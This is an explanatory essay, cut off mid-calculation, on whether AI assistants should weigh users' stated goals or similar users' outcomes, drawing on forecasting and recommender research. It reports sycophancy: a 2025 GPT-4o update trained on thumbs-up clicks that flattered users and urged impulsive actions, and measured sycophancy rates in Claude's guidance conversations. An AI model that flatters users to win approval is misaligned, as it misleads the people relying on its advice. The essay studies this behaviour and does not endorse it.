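# Should an AI assistant go by what a user says they want or by how similar users fared?

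## The question and what it turns on

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer requests in ordinary language and increasingly act on them by searching, booking or applying for things. Many of these requests concern the user's own life. In a random sample of one million conversations with Claude, roughly 6% of people wanted to know what they themselves should do, and 26% of those conversations were about work and careers, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). About 70% of job seekers now use generative AI to research employers, according to figures from the job site Indeed reported in Stoller's *Job seekers are asking ChatGPT what it’s really like to work* (2026). For job seekers in Generation Z, AI has overtaken family and romantic partners as a source of advice, according to Nam's *Gen Z turns to AI for personal advice* (2026).

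To advise someone on a choice, an assistant has to predict what will turn out well for them. It can base that prediction on what the person says they want and how they expect to feel about it, or on records of how people with similar histories fared after similar choices. These often lead to the same advice, but when they don't, the assistant has to give one more weight. Psychologists, statisticians, economists and medical ethicists studied versions of this problem long before AI assistants existed.

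### A job search

Suppose Marta, who is 31 and has written marketing copy for seven years, asks an assistant to find her a job as a reporter on a local newspaper. The assistant can consult records of several thousand people who left marketing for other work. Two years later, those who became reporters rated their jobs 5.9 out of 10 on average, while those who became communications officers for hospitals and town councils rated theirs 7.1. One in nine applications for communications jobs led to an offer, compared with one in thirty for reporting jobs. (These figures are invented.) Marta has not mentioned communications work. What should the assistant search for, and what should it tell her?

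Parts of this case already exist. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) tested a recommender on Sweden's largest online job board. It showed job seekers the vacancies viewed by people who had clicked on the same advertisements. In preliminary results from the trial of 1.9 million users, employment within six months was about 0.7% higher among those who saw the recommendations. France's public employment service had one recommender based on job seekers' stated preferences and another that predicted hiring. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) compared and combined the two in two field experiments. Neither the Swedish clicks nor the French hiring records measure whether people liked the jobs they got.

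Marta's request is a *stated goal*, meaning what a user says they want. She probably also has an *own forecast*, a prediction of how satisfied she will be as a reporter, though she hasn't voiced one. The two don't always agree, since someone with debts may ask for a job they fully expect to dislike. *Satisfaction* is how good a person judges the result to be after living with it, so it doesn't include Marta's delight on the day of the offer or her opinion of the assistant's answer.

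The records are *outcome data*, meaning what happened to other people after they made a choice, including how satisfied they were. Marta's assistant has two kinds. The ratings help predict whether she would like a job, and the hiring rates help predict whether she would get it. A job can score high on one and low on the other. *Similar users* are people whose past ratings, behaviour or circumstances resemble the user's. In the example, they share Marta's career in marketing. If the assistant instead matched her with people who had similar reasons for leaving marketing, it would select a different group, perhaps with a different average, and the records alone are not enough to determine which group is the right one.

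### Three things a stated goal can be

When Marta says "Find me a job as a reporter", her request can be evidence about what will satisfy her. It can also be an instruction, or express an aim she values whether or not achieving it satisfies her. Other people's outcomes bear differently on each, and much confusion comes from treating a stated goal as only one of them.

Marta's request is evidence that she would rate reporting work highly. She knows that she likes talking to strangers and is sick of slide decks, and people who ask for reporting jobs probably enjoy reporting more than people who would never think of asking. Her request should therefore raise anyone's estimate of her rating. The 5.9 in the records is also evidence of how she would rate the work, so an assistant can weigh it against her request. If the records are good enough and the group is similar enough to her, the records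 can outweigh what she said.

How reliably a written statement shows what someone wants depends partly on how well they write. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent choosing for them. One agent received only the instructions, and another only the 13 choices. On 13 new pairs, the agent with the instructions predicted 71% of the person's own choices, and the agent with the past choices predicted 74%. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions. But when an AI wrote the instructions, an agent using them predicted about as well as one given all 13 choices, which suggests that people's difficulty lay largely in putting their preferences into words. Choosing between lotteries is very different from choosing a career, and the experiment used each person's own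 past choices, not other people's. Still, it shows that a stated goal can mislead even when the person isn't mistaken about what they want.

An instruction, by contrast, tells the assistant what to do, and Marta's has authority because her job search is hers to run. Facts about former copywriters don't change what she asked for, which was reporting jobs. But records of other people can help an assistant understand an instruction. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with an extremely long layover, having never thought to rule one out. Knowing that most travellers hate long layovers would help an assistant work out what this one meant, but it would not entitle the assistant to book a flight to Boston instead.

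AI models differ in how much weight they give a person's written instructions. In the lottery experiment, when a person's instructions and past choices led to conflicting predictions, Claude was more likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions.

People also have aims other than their own satisfaction. Marta may think that her town needs somebody to sit through council meetings, and she may want to be that person even if the evenings are dull and the pay is poor. A forecast of lower satisfaction would give her no reason to think the goal mistaken. The economist Amartya Sen criticised the view that people are self-interested and act to satisfy their own preferences, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on his work to argue that choices reflect identity, social institutions, adaptation and power as well as welfare. Identity is a reason to take an aim seriously,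 but adaptation and power are reasons for some caution, since a person who has got used to narrow prospects, or given in to pressure, may state a goal that is less their own than it sounds.

When the goal is an end in itself, outcome data can still inform the means. It can help show which newspapers take people without a journalism degree, whether the copywriters who got in freelanced first, and why the ones who quit did so. The one-in-thirty hiring rate is also a reason to apply widely and build up a portfolio, however Marta interprets the 5.9.

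So outcome data compete with a stated goal only when the goal serves as evidence. But one sentence usually serves as evidence, aim and instruction at once, in proportions the user has never worked out. It can help to ask Marta whether she would still want the job if she knew she would be less happy in it. If she says no, the goal was mostly a forecast, and the records are worth considering. If she says yes, it was an aim. She may also reply that she asked for a search, not an opinion, in which case the assistant should treat the goal as an instruction.

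Two disputes remain. The first is whether a user's stated wishes or the outcomes of similar users better predict satisfaction, which is a matter for measurement. The second is whether a better prediction gives an assistant any right to depart from what the user said. This is a question about authority that greater accuracy alone cannot settle, and developers have written rules on it for their assistants.

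### How other people's ratings already shape an assistant

An assistant that went purely by Marta's word is not on offer, because other people's judgements shaped it before she typed anything. Developers start with a model trained to predict text and tune it on examples of good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a *reward model*, a second program fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give the usual formula. If answers *i* and *j* have scores *rᵢ* and *rⱼ*, the probability that a person prefers *i* is

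P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula has no term for who is asking. Developers typically pool everyone's choices into one reward model, so if half the raters prefer blunt career advice and half prefer encouragement, both styles get about the same score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) counts this failure to account for disagreement as a major limitation of the standard method and of many proposed replacements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the pooling to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it, and warns that rare but important preferences can disappear in the average.

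Training can also use ratings from ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at the time, usually well before anyone can know whether the advice was good. An assistant can therefore be trained on many people's ratings and still learn very little about how their choices turned out.

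Much personalisation, though meant to fit the individual, also relies on data about other users. An older technique, *collaborative filtering*, predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people who rated other items similarly. As Wang, Lin and colleagues explain in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), it uses patterns across the population to make up for how little a service knows about any one user. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) builds collaborative filtering into the reward for AI agents, using a graph that links users to items.

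Bose and colleagues applied the idea to reward models. Their method learns a small set of basic scoring functions from many users, then describes each user by the weight it gives each function. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user, the method keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights, using a handful of that person's choices. It would therefore represent Marta's taste as a blend of patterns found in other people.

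It is unclear whether the individual weights add anything, and a "personalised" score may be little more than the population's score. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal part, and applied the method to two large sets of real preferences. On one, deleting the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and on the other, the personal part gave no reliable benefit. For new users, fitting a personal part to five choices made predictions slightly worse. The method did recover individual tastes that the researchers had planted in the data, although it could have missed weaker or differently encoded ones. They also report that a bug affected the accuracies originally published for *LoRe*.

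Assistants also pass on other people's experience more directly, by citing employee reviews. According to figures Stoller reported, roughly 40% of the sources that assistants cite when job seekers ask about a company's culture come from Glassdoor and Indeed. Employee reviews are much closer to outcome data than thumbs-up clicks, since they come from people who have done the work.

### The case for each side

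One reason to go by what Marta says is that she knows why she does things, while a service can see what she does but mostly has to guess why. Wang and colleagues point out that the same laptop search may be for work or for a gift, and that no platform's logs contain a user's offline life or private reasons. In their study, an AI agent ranked products that 15 participants might buy. Adding Google and YouTube records to the participants' Amazon history raised the share of trials in which a product they later bought ranked in the top five from 86.6% to 90.0%. This supports the claim that one service sees only part of what a person does, though it doesn't test how useful stated reasons are.

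People's behaviour can also conflict with their goals. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe a student who is learning a subject and keeps requesting direct answers. A model that adapted to these requests would give the answers, but hints would better serve the student's learning. Marta may also differ from the average ex-copywriter in the respect that matters. She will do the job and live with the consequences if it goes badly. If the assistant searches for something else without telling her, she loses the chance to make the decision, and perhaps some of her ability to revise it later.

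The case for using outcome data starts with Marta's inexperience. She has never worked as a reporter, so she can only imagine how satisfied she would be, and people make systematic errors when they imagine this. Several thousand people have made a similar move, and their ratings measure how satisfied they were afterwards. Marta also can't be relied on to tell which source to trust. When Ellis and Huang let people hand their decisions either to an agent with their written instructions or to an agent with their past choices, the proportion who picked the better agent was not significantly above 50%.

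An assistant that defers to users can also fail, by simply agreeing with them. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations, and in 18% of those in which the user pushed back. Most people who name a job do so because they think it will suit them. If that is true of Marta, the 7.1 is relevant to her goal, and an assistant that sends her thirty reporting vacancies without mentioning it has followed her request but neglected her reason for making it.

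## How well people predict what will satisfy them

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an *affective forecast*. According to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, people make one in three steps. If a friend asked Marta how she would like being a reporter, she would first imagine the work, perhaps a morning in court and then a story with her name on it. Imagining this would make her feel a small emotion. She would then base her prediction on what she imagined, how it made her feel and her current situation. Her prediction could be wrong because the imagined morning leaves out most of the job, and because almost any alternative might appeal to her after seven years of slide decks.

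People usually know whether an event will feel good or bad. They make errors in predicting how strongly they will feel and for how long, according to a review by the Happier Lives Institute, *Affective forecasting* (2022). Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, call the tendency to overestimate both the *impact bias* and give two causes. One is *focalism*, in which people think about the event and underestimate how much the rest of their lives will occupy them. The other is that people don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happens to them, and making sense of it speeds their recovery, especially from bad events. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, had earlier compared this recovery to an immune system that works without people noticing.

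Kidney patients show the typical pattern of correctly expecting a benefit but overestimating its size. Before a transplant, they predicted that their quality of life would be about 25 points higher on a 100-point scale a year later. Afterwards they rated the improvement at 15 points, the Happier Lives Institute reports. They also remembered their life before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time, which would have made it hard for them to notice the mistake.

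Other studies compare one group's expectations with another group's reports. On a scale from −2 to +2, dialysis patients rated their mood at 0.7 and healthy people rated theirs at 0.8. Yet healthy people expected their mood to be −0.4 if they were patients. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that people in California and the American Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, although both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. Californians did like their weather better, but weather mattered less to their lives as a whole than people assumed.

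Focalism causes more trouble when people compare options, because they focus on whatever differs most visibly. In a study that the Happier Lives Institute describes, students waiting to be randomly assigned to a dormitory for three years predicted that the buildings, which differed a lot, would affect their happiness more than the social life, which differed less. When researchers asked them directly, the same students said that social life was more important. Marta could make this mistake with job advertisements, because she can see from them whether she would write bylined articles or press releases, but not which manager she would get on with.

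She may also expect to regret it if she never tries reporting. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people who made fairly high offers in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. But people also underestimate some feelings, such as how much they will enjoy talking to a stranger, as Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) point out in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*.

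### What researchers ask and what people answer

How bad these forecasts look depends partly on how the questions are worded. In the usual study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterward. Once the event has happened, the researchers ask how happy people feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that many people take the first question to be about the event. Someone who predicts their feelings about an election and later reports their feelings about life will look like a poor forecaster even if the prediction was right.

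To test this, the researchers asked students before the 2008 US presidential election how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. The analysis covered 394 students who clearly preferred Obama or his opponent, John McCain. In the days after Obama's victory, the researchers asked half of these students how happy they were in general and the other half how happy they were with the result. Among those asked about their general happiness, both camps had predicted more extreme feelings than they reported, and McCain's supporters felt much better than they had expected. Among those asked about the result, McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings accurately, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted.

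The correlation between forecast and experience was 0.89 when people were later asked about the result and 0.30 when they were asked about their happiness in general. (A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) The 0.89 somewhat overstates how well people forecast their feelings, because it pools supporters of both candidates and so in part reflects only the fact that people knew which candidate they wanted.

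A follow-up supported the suspicion about wording. Of 99 students who answered a general question about a future election, 75% said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when thinking about the result. The researchers then clarified the question for some students awaiting an exam grade. Most of the students did worse than they expected. With the usual wording, the disappointed students had predicted a happiness of 4.42 out of 9 and later reported 6.36. Another group first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. The disappointed students in that group had predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error about two thirds smaller.

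When asked about the grade itself, the disappointed students predicted an average of 4.34 and felt an average of 4.04, which is close. But across all the students who answered that question, the correlation between forecast and experience was only 0.31, so many individual predictions were far off.

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. When researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, people had overestimated by an average of 0.80 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread). When researchers asked about the event itself, the average was 0.37 after a delay and roughly zero immediately after the event.

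Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis omitted contrary studies, miscoded others and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that removing those experiments raised the 0.37 estimate to 0.53, but that the error was still largest for general questions asked after a delay. For questions asked about an event immediately after it, Wilson and Gilbert's recoding of four of the seven studies raised the estimate from about zero to 0.50. With so few studies, the pooled figures can't settle how well people forecast their feelings about an event. The election and exam experiments are better evidence because they varied the question while keeping the event the same.

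The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their overall wellbeing. They also ran a new experiment in which people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad the full article would make them feel. The average prediction was 4.92 out of 9. Other people read the full article and felt almost as bad immediately afterwards, averaging 4.33, but those who watched a neutral two-minute video between reading the article and rating their feelings averaged 2.93.

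Lench and colleagues later distinguished how strongly people feel about an event from how often they feel that way and how the event affects their mood. They studied 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted the strength of their emotion more accurately than its frequency or the event's effect on their mood, and they overestimated the effect on mood more as time passed. The researchers attribute this to people thinking about an event less over time, even though it tends to stay about as important to them.

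For an assistant, it matters what Marta hopes to get from the job. Job satisfaction is a judgement about the job, so predicting it resembles the questions people answer fairly well. If she hopes that reporting will make her a happier person throughout the day, she is making the kind of forecast people get wrong. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, came close to measuring satisfaction of the first kind. They asked 295 people how they would feel about an event in their own lives four weeks away, such as buying a home or having dinner with a mother-in-law. Forecasts averaged 6.99 out of 10 and experience averaged 7.49, and the two were strongly correlated.

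But these people knew what to expect, because the researchers accepted only events whose outcome was almost certain. Marta has to predict both what a job will be like in two years and how she will react to it, and the job may change what she values. These experiments don't show that she could do that as well as someone can predict how they will feel at a family dinner.

### Right order, wrong level

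A forecast that overestimates a feeling can still be useful. Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling distinguished *absolute accuracy*, or how close a forecast comes to the actual rating, from *relative accuracy*, or whether people who forecast higher ratings later give higher ones. They reanalysed the raw data from 11 articles, which covered 16 studies and 1,074 participants. People did better on relative accuracy than their absolute errors suggested, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*. Gosling's example is a clinic whose clients generally overestimate how upset a positive HIV test would make them. The clinic could still use their forecasts to decide who most needs a counsellor.

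Levine and colleagues report a modest average correlation of 0.28 in those studies. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher forecast will end up with the higher rating about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation also measures differences between people, while Marta needs to compare jobs. A cheerful person who correctly expects to be happier than a gloomy one may still be unable to tell which of two jobs she would prefer.

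In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people predicted each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, then rated their feelings on a 100-point scale up to nine times that day. They overestimated their positive feelings by only about 3 points and their negative ones by about 6. They could also tell their own better days from worse ones, though they exaggerated the difference. When someone forecast 10 points more positive feeling than they usually forecast, they felt about 2.6 points more than usual.

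In a second study, 69 people named the event they least looked forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel, each morning for two weeks. They expected to feel slightly more negative and slightly less positive than they reported that evening, with errors of about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. They also distinguished worse events from milder ones.

Forecasts for a whole week did less well. They predicted the average of people's ratings during the week but were not reliably related to how people rated the week afterwards. A programming error limited the second comparison to 157 people. The result is still a reason for caution about predicting satisfaction, which is also a judgement people make looking back.

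A small example shows how a forecast can be badly biased and still informative. Suppose a man predicts how satisfied he would be in four jobs and then does each for a year. (The figures are invented.)

| Job | Forecast | Actual satisfaction | Forecast minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Cooking | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Library work | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Sales | 4 | 2 | 2 |

His forecasts are too high by 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, an average of 2. A standard measure of their accuracy is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared gaps between predictions and outcomes. Here it is (4 + 9 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 4.5. Guessing 5 for every job would give a lower error, 3.5, but would not help him choose, whereas his own forecasts correctly rank teaching first and sales last.

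Subtracting 2 from each forecast cuts the error to 0.5. This works because mean squared error has two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The variance measures how much the errors differ from one another. In the example, the average error contributes 2² = 4 and the variance contributes 0.5. Subtracting a constant removes the 4 but leaves the 0.5, which arises because the man misjudged cooking and library work relative to the rest.

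Subtraction alone usually isn't enough to correct real forecasts, because people tend to expect good events to feel better than they do and bad events to feel worse. The correction is to pull each forecast towards the person's usual level. In the daily study, people forecast a positive feeling of about 47 on average and experienced about 43. If a typical participant forecast 67 for tomorrow, 20 points above their usual forecast, the best estimate would be 43 + 0.26 × 20, or about 48. That is still a better day than usual, but by about 5 points rather than 20.

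To make such a correction, an assistant needs to know what people expected as well as how things turned out. Marta's records contain former copywriters' ratings of their new jobs, but not the ratings they had predicted. Without those, it's impossible to tell from the 5.9 whether people who become reporters expect too much.

Correcting every forecast by the same amount also leaves the top option unchanged. Suppose Marta forecasts 8 for reporting and 7 for communications work. If both forecasts are 2 points too high, reporting still wins by 6 to 5. But if the thought of a byline inflates only her reporting forecast, by 3 points, her real ratings would be 5 and 7, and she would choose the wrong job. An assistant should therefore worry most about errors that favour one option, like the students' preoccupation with buildings.

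There are ways to reduce such errors. In an experiment that Levine and colleagues describe, students overestimated a big game's effect on their happiness less when they first wrote out in detail how they would spend the days after it. An assistant could ask Marta to describe an ordinary Tuesday as a reporter, hour by hour. She could also ask a reporter how the work feels and base her forecast on the answer, a method psychologists call *surrogation*.

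### Goals that are not yet formed

Marta can only forecast her reaction to things she has thought of. If she doesn't know that local reporters often work evenings, she has no view on evening work to give an assistant, and neither her stated goal nor her forecast reflects it.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) presents a model of shoppers who need help working out some of their preferences. It groups product features by the kind of help shoppers need, using a distinction from economics. Shoppers can say what price they want if asked, but they may not know which neckline they like until they see some, and they may need an explanation before they can choose between two fabrics. In a study with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Participants could state a preference in 85% of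 cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study didn't test whether they would have been happy with the sweater.

The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which AI agents advise simulated shoppers with half-formed preferences about clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The agent can talk with the shopper for up to five turns before recommending five items, and it succeeds if the shopper picks the target. None of the five models they tested scored above 56% in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation.

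These models are older than today's best, so their scores are weak evidence of what current assistants can do, but how they failed is more informative. They asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but they did not explain technical features, and they often described items using only the features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions with complete ones, its accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Giving two of the models the shopper's past ratings brought no clear improvement, so in this test those ratings did not make up for telling shoppers too little about their options.

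A newer benchmark, *AcCoRD* (2026), includes simulated shoppers who want something the shop doesn't stock and settle for a second choice when the search fails. Marta may be in a similar position if no newspaper hires her, and she may not have thought about her second choice yet.

Assistants can learn to help users discover what they want. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed DiscoverLLM, which trains a model on simulated users whose wishes run from broad to specific. A user might first want a poem about an animal, realise on seeing one about a dog that it should be about a pet, and later settle on a cat. The model earns a point for each wish it helps the user discover and loses up to a point for a long answer. The trained models uncovered around 10% more wishes than the best alternatives, and their conversations were about a third shorter. In a trial with 75 people doing writing tasks,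 users were also more satisfied and finished sooner.

Marta can't try out a career the way a writer can see a draft within minutes and say what is wrong with it. Kim and colleagues also assume that users' wishes already exist and only need to be recognised, so their simulated assistant can't talk anyone into a wish they weren't disposed to have. They acknowledge that a real user may start with no direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what that user comes to want. If Marta decides on communications work after an assistant has described it first and most vividly, her new goal is weaker evidence of what will satisfy her than if she had heard about both jobs in equal detail.

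## When another person's experience predicts better

The advantage of surrogation is that Marta doesn't have to imagine the job. If a reporter rates it 6 out of 10, she predicts 6 for herself. The reporter's rating already reflects the evening meetings, the editor and the pay, as well as things Marta would never have thought of. The drawback is that Marta might feel differently about the same job.

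*My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson in which one group of people received a prize, did a tedious task and reported how they felt. The researchers told a second group to expect the same prize and task. Those who knew only how one member of the first group had felt predicted their own feelings accurately, but those who knew what the prize was predicted badly, probably because they pictured the prize and neglected the task.

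### Speed dates and personality types

Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson published the best-known test of surrogation in 2009. Gilbert's summary in the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) was that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is more useful than "knowing anything about the experience itself".

In the first experiment, female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile with details such as his height, hometown and favourite film. The others saw only how another woman had rated her own date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date and then saw what the other group had seen, so all the women had the same information when their dates began. Predictions based on the other woman's rating had errors 49% smaller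 than those based on the profile, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009).

National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* points out that the women who relied on profiles enjoyed their dates more than they had expected. Men overselling themselves in their profiles therefore can't explain the difference.

In the second experiment, which tested an unpleasant event, 88 students each wrote a story, supposedly so that a peer could use it to classify them as one of three personality types. Type A was flattering, B was neutral, and C described people who "sacrifice their beliefs because they seek contentment rather than challenge". Half the students read the descriptions and predicted how they would feel about each result. The other half made their predictions knowing only how another student had felt about being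 classified as type C. Everyone was then classified as type C. The students who had seen another student's reaction made prediction errors 63% smaller than those who had read the descriptions.

Most people did not believe that another person's experience would predict better. Of the women who went on dates, 75% thought the profile would have helped them more in predicting that date, and 84% thought so for a future date with a different man. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that both groups also preferred to have the profile next time. When the researchers described the second experiment to 63 other students, most favored the personality descriptions.

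The dating study used a small sample, which the paper's abstract, reproduced by Bownds (2009) in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, puts at 25. (News reports give 33, presumably counting the first woman to date each of the eight men.) Conformity may also explain part of the result. Reading that someone else rated the date 85 may make a woman enjoy it more. Every woman saw the stranger's rating before her date, but only one group had it when making predictions. Any such influence would have pulled all the women's enjoyment towards that rating, making that group's predictions more accurate.

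The other method was also fairly weak, because a woman can predict little about a five-minute conversation from a photograph and a favourite film. Marta knows much more than that about writing for a living. The experiments show that one stranger's reaction can be more useful than a thin description, but Gilbert's claim about "anything" is broader than that.

His team offered two reasons to expect people's reactions to be alike. Human bodies respond similarly to many things, so people nearly everywhere prefer warmth to cold and winning to losing. People also tend to live near, work with and marry those who share their preferences. The first reason doesn't apply much to local journalism, because people have no shared, evolved attitude to things like council meetings. The second is a reason to ask someone similar, though later work by Gilbert's group casts some doubt on how much that helps.

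In *Predicting what we will like*, Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) found that people trust a friend's reaction more than a stranger's, but that a stranger's is sometimes just as useful. They also found that a stranger's reaction is sometimes a better guide than a description, which is more modest than the 2009 conclusion. In a project report on the grants database Grantome, the group says it replicated its results with Korean participants. Both follow-ups come from the laboratory that ran the original experiments, so they are weaker support than independent replications would be.

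### People use other people's reports, but not much

In the 2009 experiments, the people who relied on another person's experience had no other information when they made their forecasts. Marta will always know something about reporting, and an assistant shouldn't hide the job description from her. Walsh and Ayton looked at what people do when, like her, they have both kinds of information.

In the first of their five studies, they asked people, nearly all of them students, to imagine having kidney disease and predict how happy they would be a year later, on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten real patients had reported an average of 6.5. Among the 591 people in the analysis, those who read only a description of the illness and its treatment predicted 3.83. Those who saw only the patients' average, without learning what the illness was, predicted 5.69. Those given both the description and the average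 predicted 4.36, only about a fifth of the way from 3.83 to the patients' 6.5.

Perhaps people already had firm ideas about dialysis, so for the third study Walsh and Ayton invented an illness, "piciloma", and varied how happy its supposed sufferers were. In the fourth, they raised the number of sufferers from 10 to 1,000. These are the average predictions:

| Sufferers' reported happiness | 10 sufferers, no description | 1,000 sufferers, no description | 10 sufferers, with description |
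|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.95 | 4.01 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 4.78 | 5.07 | 5.01 |
| 7 | 5.85 | 5.97 | 5.42 |

When the sufferers' reported happiness rose by four points, people without a description raised their predictions by about two points, while people with a description raised theirs by less than one point. Sample size made no reliable difference. In the fifth study, a longer response scale didn't change the pattern either, so the discounting wasn't just caused by people running out of room at the ends of the scale.

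In the second study, the reports influenced participants' predictions for someone close to them about as much as their predictions for themselves. Walsh and Ayton suggest that people may see both themselves and those close to them as special cases.

None of the participants went on to develop kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton judged a prediction's accuracy by how close it came to the patients' average of 6.5. This is a fair test only if patients' reports are a good guide to how other people would feel, so the results can't show that they are. In the later studies the reported happiness was made up, so a prediction that differed from it wasn't necessarily wrong. The five studies are good evidence that people make little use of others' reports, but they don't show how much weight those reports deserve.

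Walsh and Ayton suggest telling job applicants about employees' well-being as well as about the job. For example, an assistant could tell Marta that former copywriters rate reporting 5.9. If she is like the participants in these studies, the number will shift her forecast a little, and less if she has also read a detailed job advertisement.

### From one stranger to several

A single reporter may have unusual tastes or a bad editor. Averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of these quirks, just as averaging guesses of an ox's weight cancels out some of the errors. Unlike those guesses, though, ratings of a job can differ without any of them being wrong. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel, Barneron and Yaniv studied whether averaging still helps in such cases.

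IESE Insight's *Taste Test* describes two laboratory studies. In one, 108 people listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the other, people watched clips from short films and predicted how much they would enjoy the full films, which they watched and rated a week later. In both, the researchers could predict a person's tastes from a simple average of other participants' judgements.

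How much the average helps depends on three conditions:

- **Taste discrimination** is how clearly a person can tell what they like from what they don't. Someone who knows hip-hop well has firm opinions about it, and gains most from people with similar tastes. Someone new to it has vaguer opinions and can learn from almost anyone.
- **Diversity** within the crowd helps because the members' peculiarities are then more likely to cancel out.
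- **Similarity** between the crowd and the person matters because an average of people with quite different tastes may be steady and still miss.

Choosing people who resemble Marta can conflict with choosing people who differ from one another, since people who resemble her also tend to resemble each other. If a crowd balances the two well, 10 to 15 opinions may be enough.

In a later experiment with the same musical set-up, Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022) showed what goes wrong when people rely on one stranger's opinion. For *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, they had 56 students in Japan rate one-minute excerpts from 24 songs on a scale from 0 to 100, then treated each student's ratings as predictions of every other student's. No student saw anyone else's ratings, so conformity could not have made the predictions look more accurate.

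Following Müller-Trede's team, they split the mean squared error into three parts. Let *M* be a person's average rating, *σ* the standard deviation of their ratings across songs, and *ρ* the correlation between two people's ratings. If G gives an opinion and R receives it, then

mean squared error = (*M*_G − *M*_R)² + (*σ*_G − *ρσ*_R)² + (1 − *ρ*²)*σ*_R²

The first part is large when one person rates generously and the other harshly. The second arises because a stranger's ratings are too extreme to serve as predictions. When two people's tastes are only loosely related and one loves a song, the other will probably like it only somewhat more than usual. The third part remains because their tastes differ. For the songs, the three parts came to roughly 150, 255 and 465, or about 870 in all. An average of several people's ratings is less extreme than a single person's, which is the main reason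 it predicts better.

A single informant can provide some of this benefit. Fujisaki and colleagues also asked the students to guess how much the average person would like each song, then averaged each student's guess with their own rating. This combined score predicted other students' ratings better than the student's own rating did, and about as well as the ratings of 1.9 people would. In a second study, in which 543 adults judged paintings, it predicted about as well as the ratings of 1.4 people would. If this carries over to jobs, Marta should ask a reporter both how much they like the work and how much they think most people would.

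### When other people win

A short calculation shows when other people's reports predict better than a person's own forecast. Suppose that job satisfaction varies between people with variance *s*², and that Marta and the people she asks are random members of the same population.

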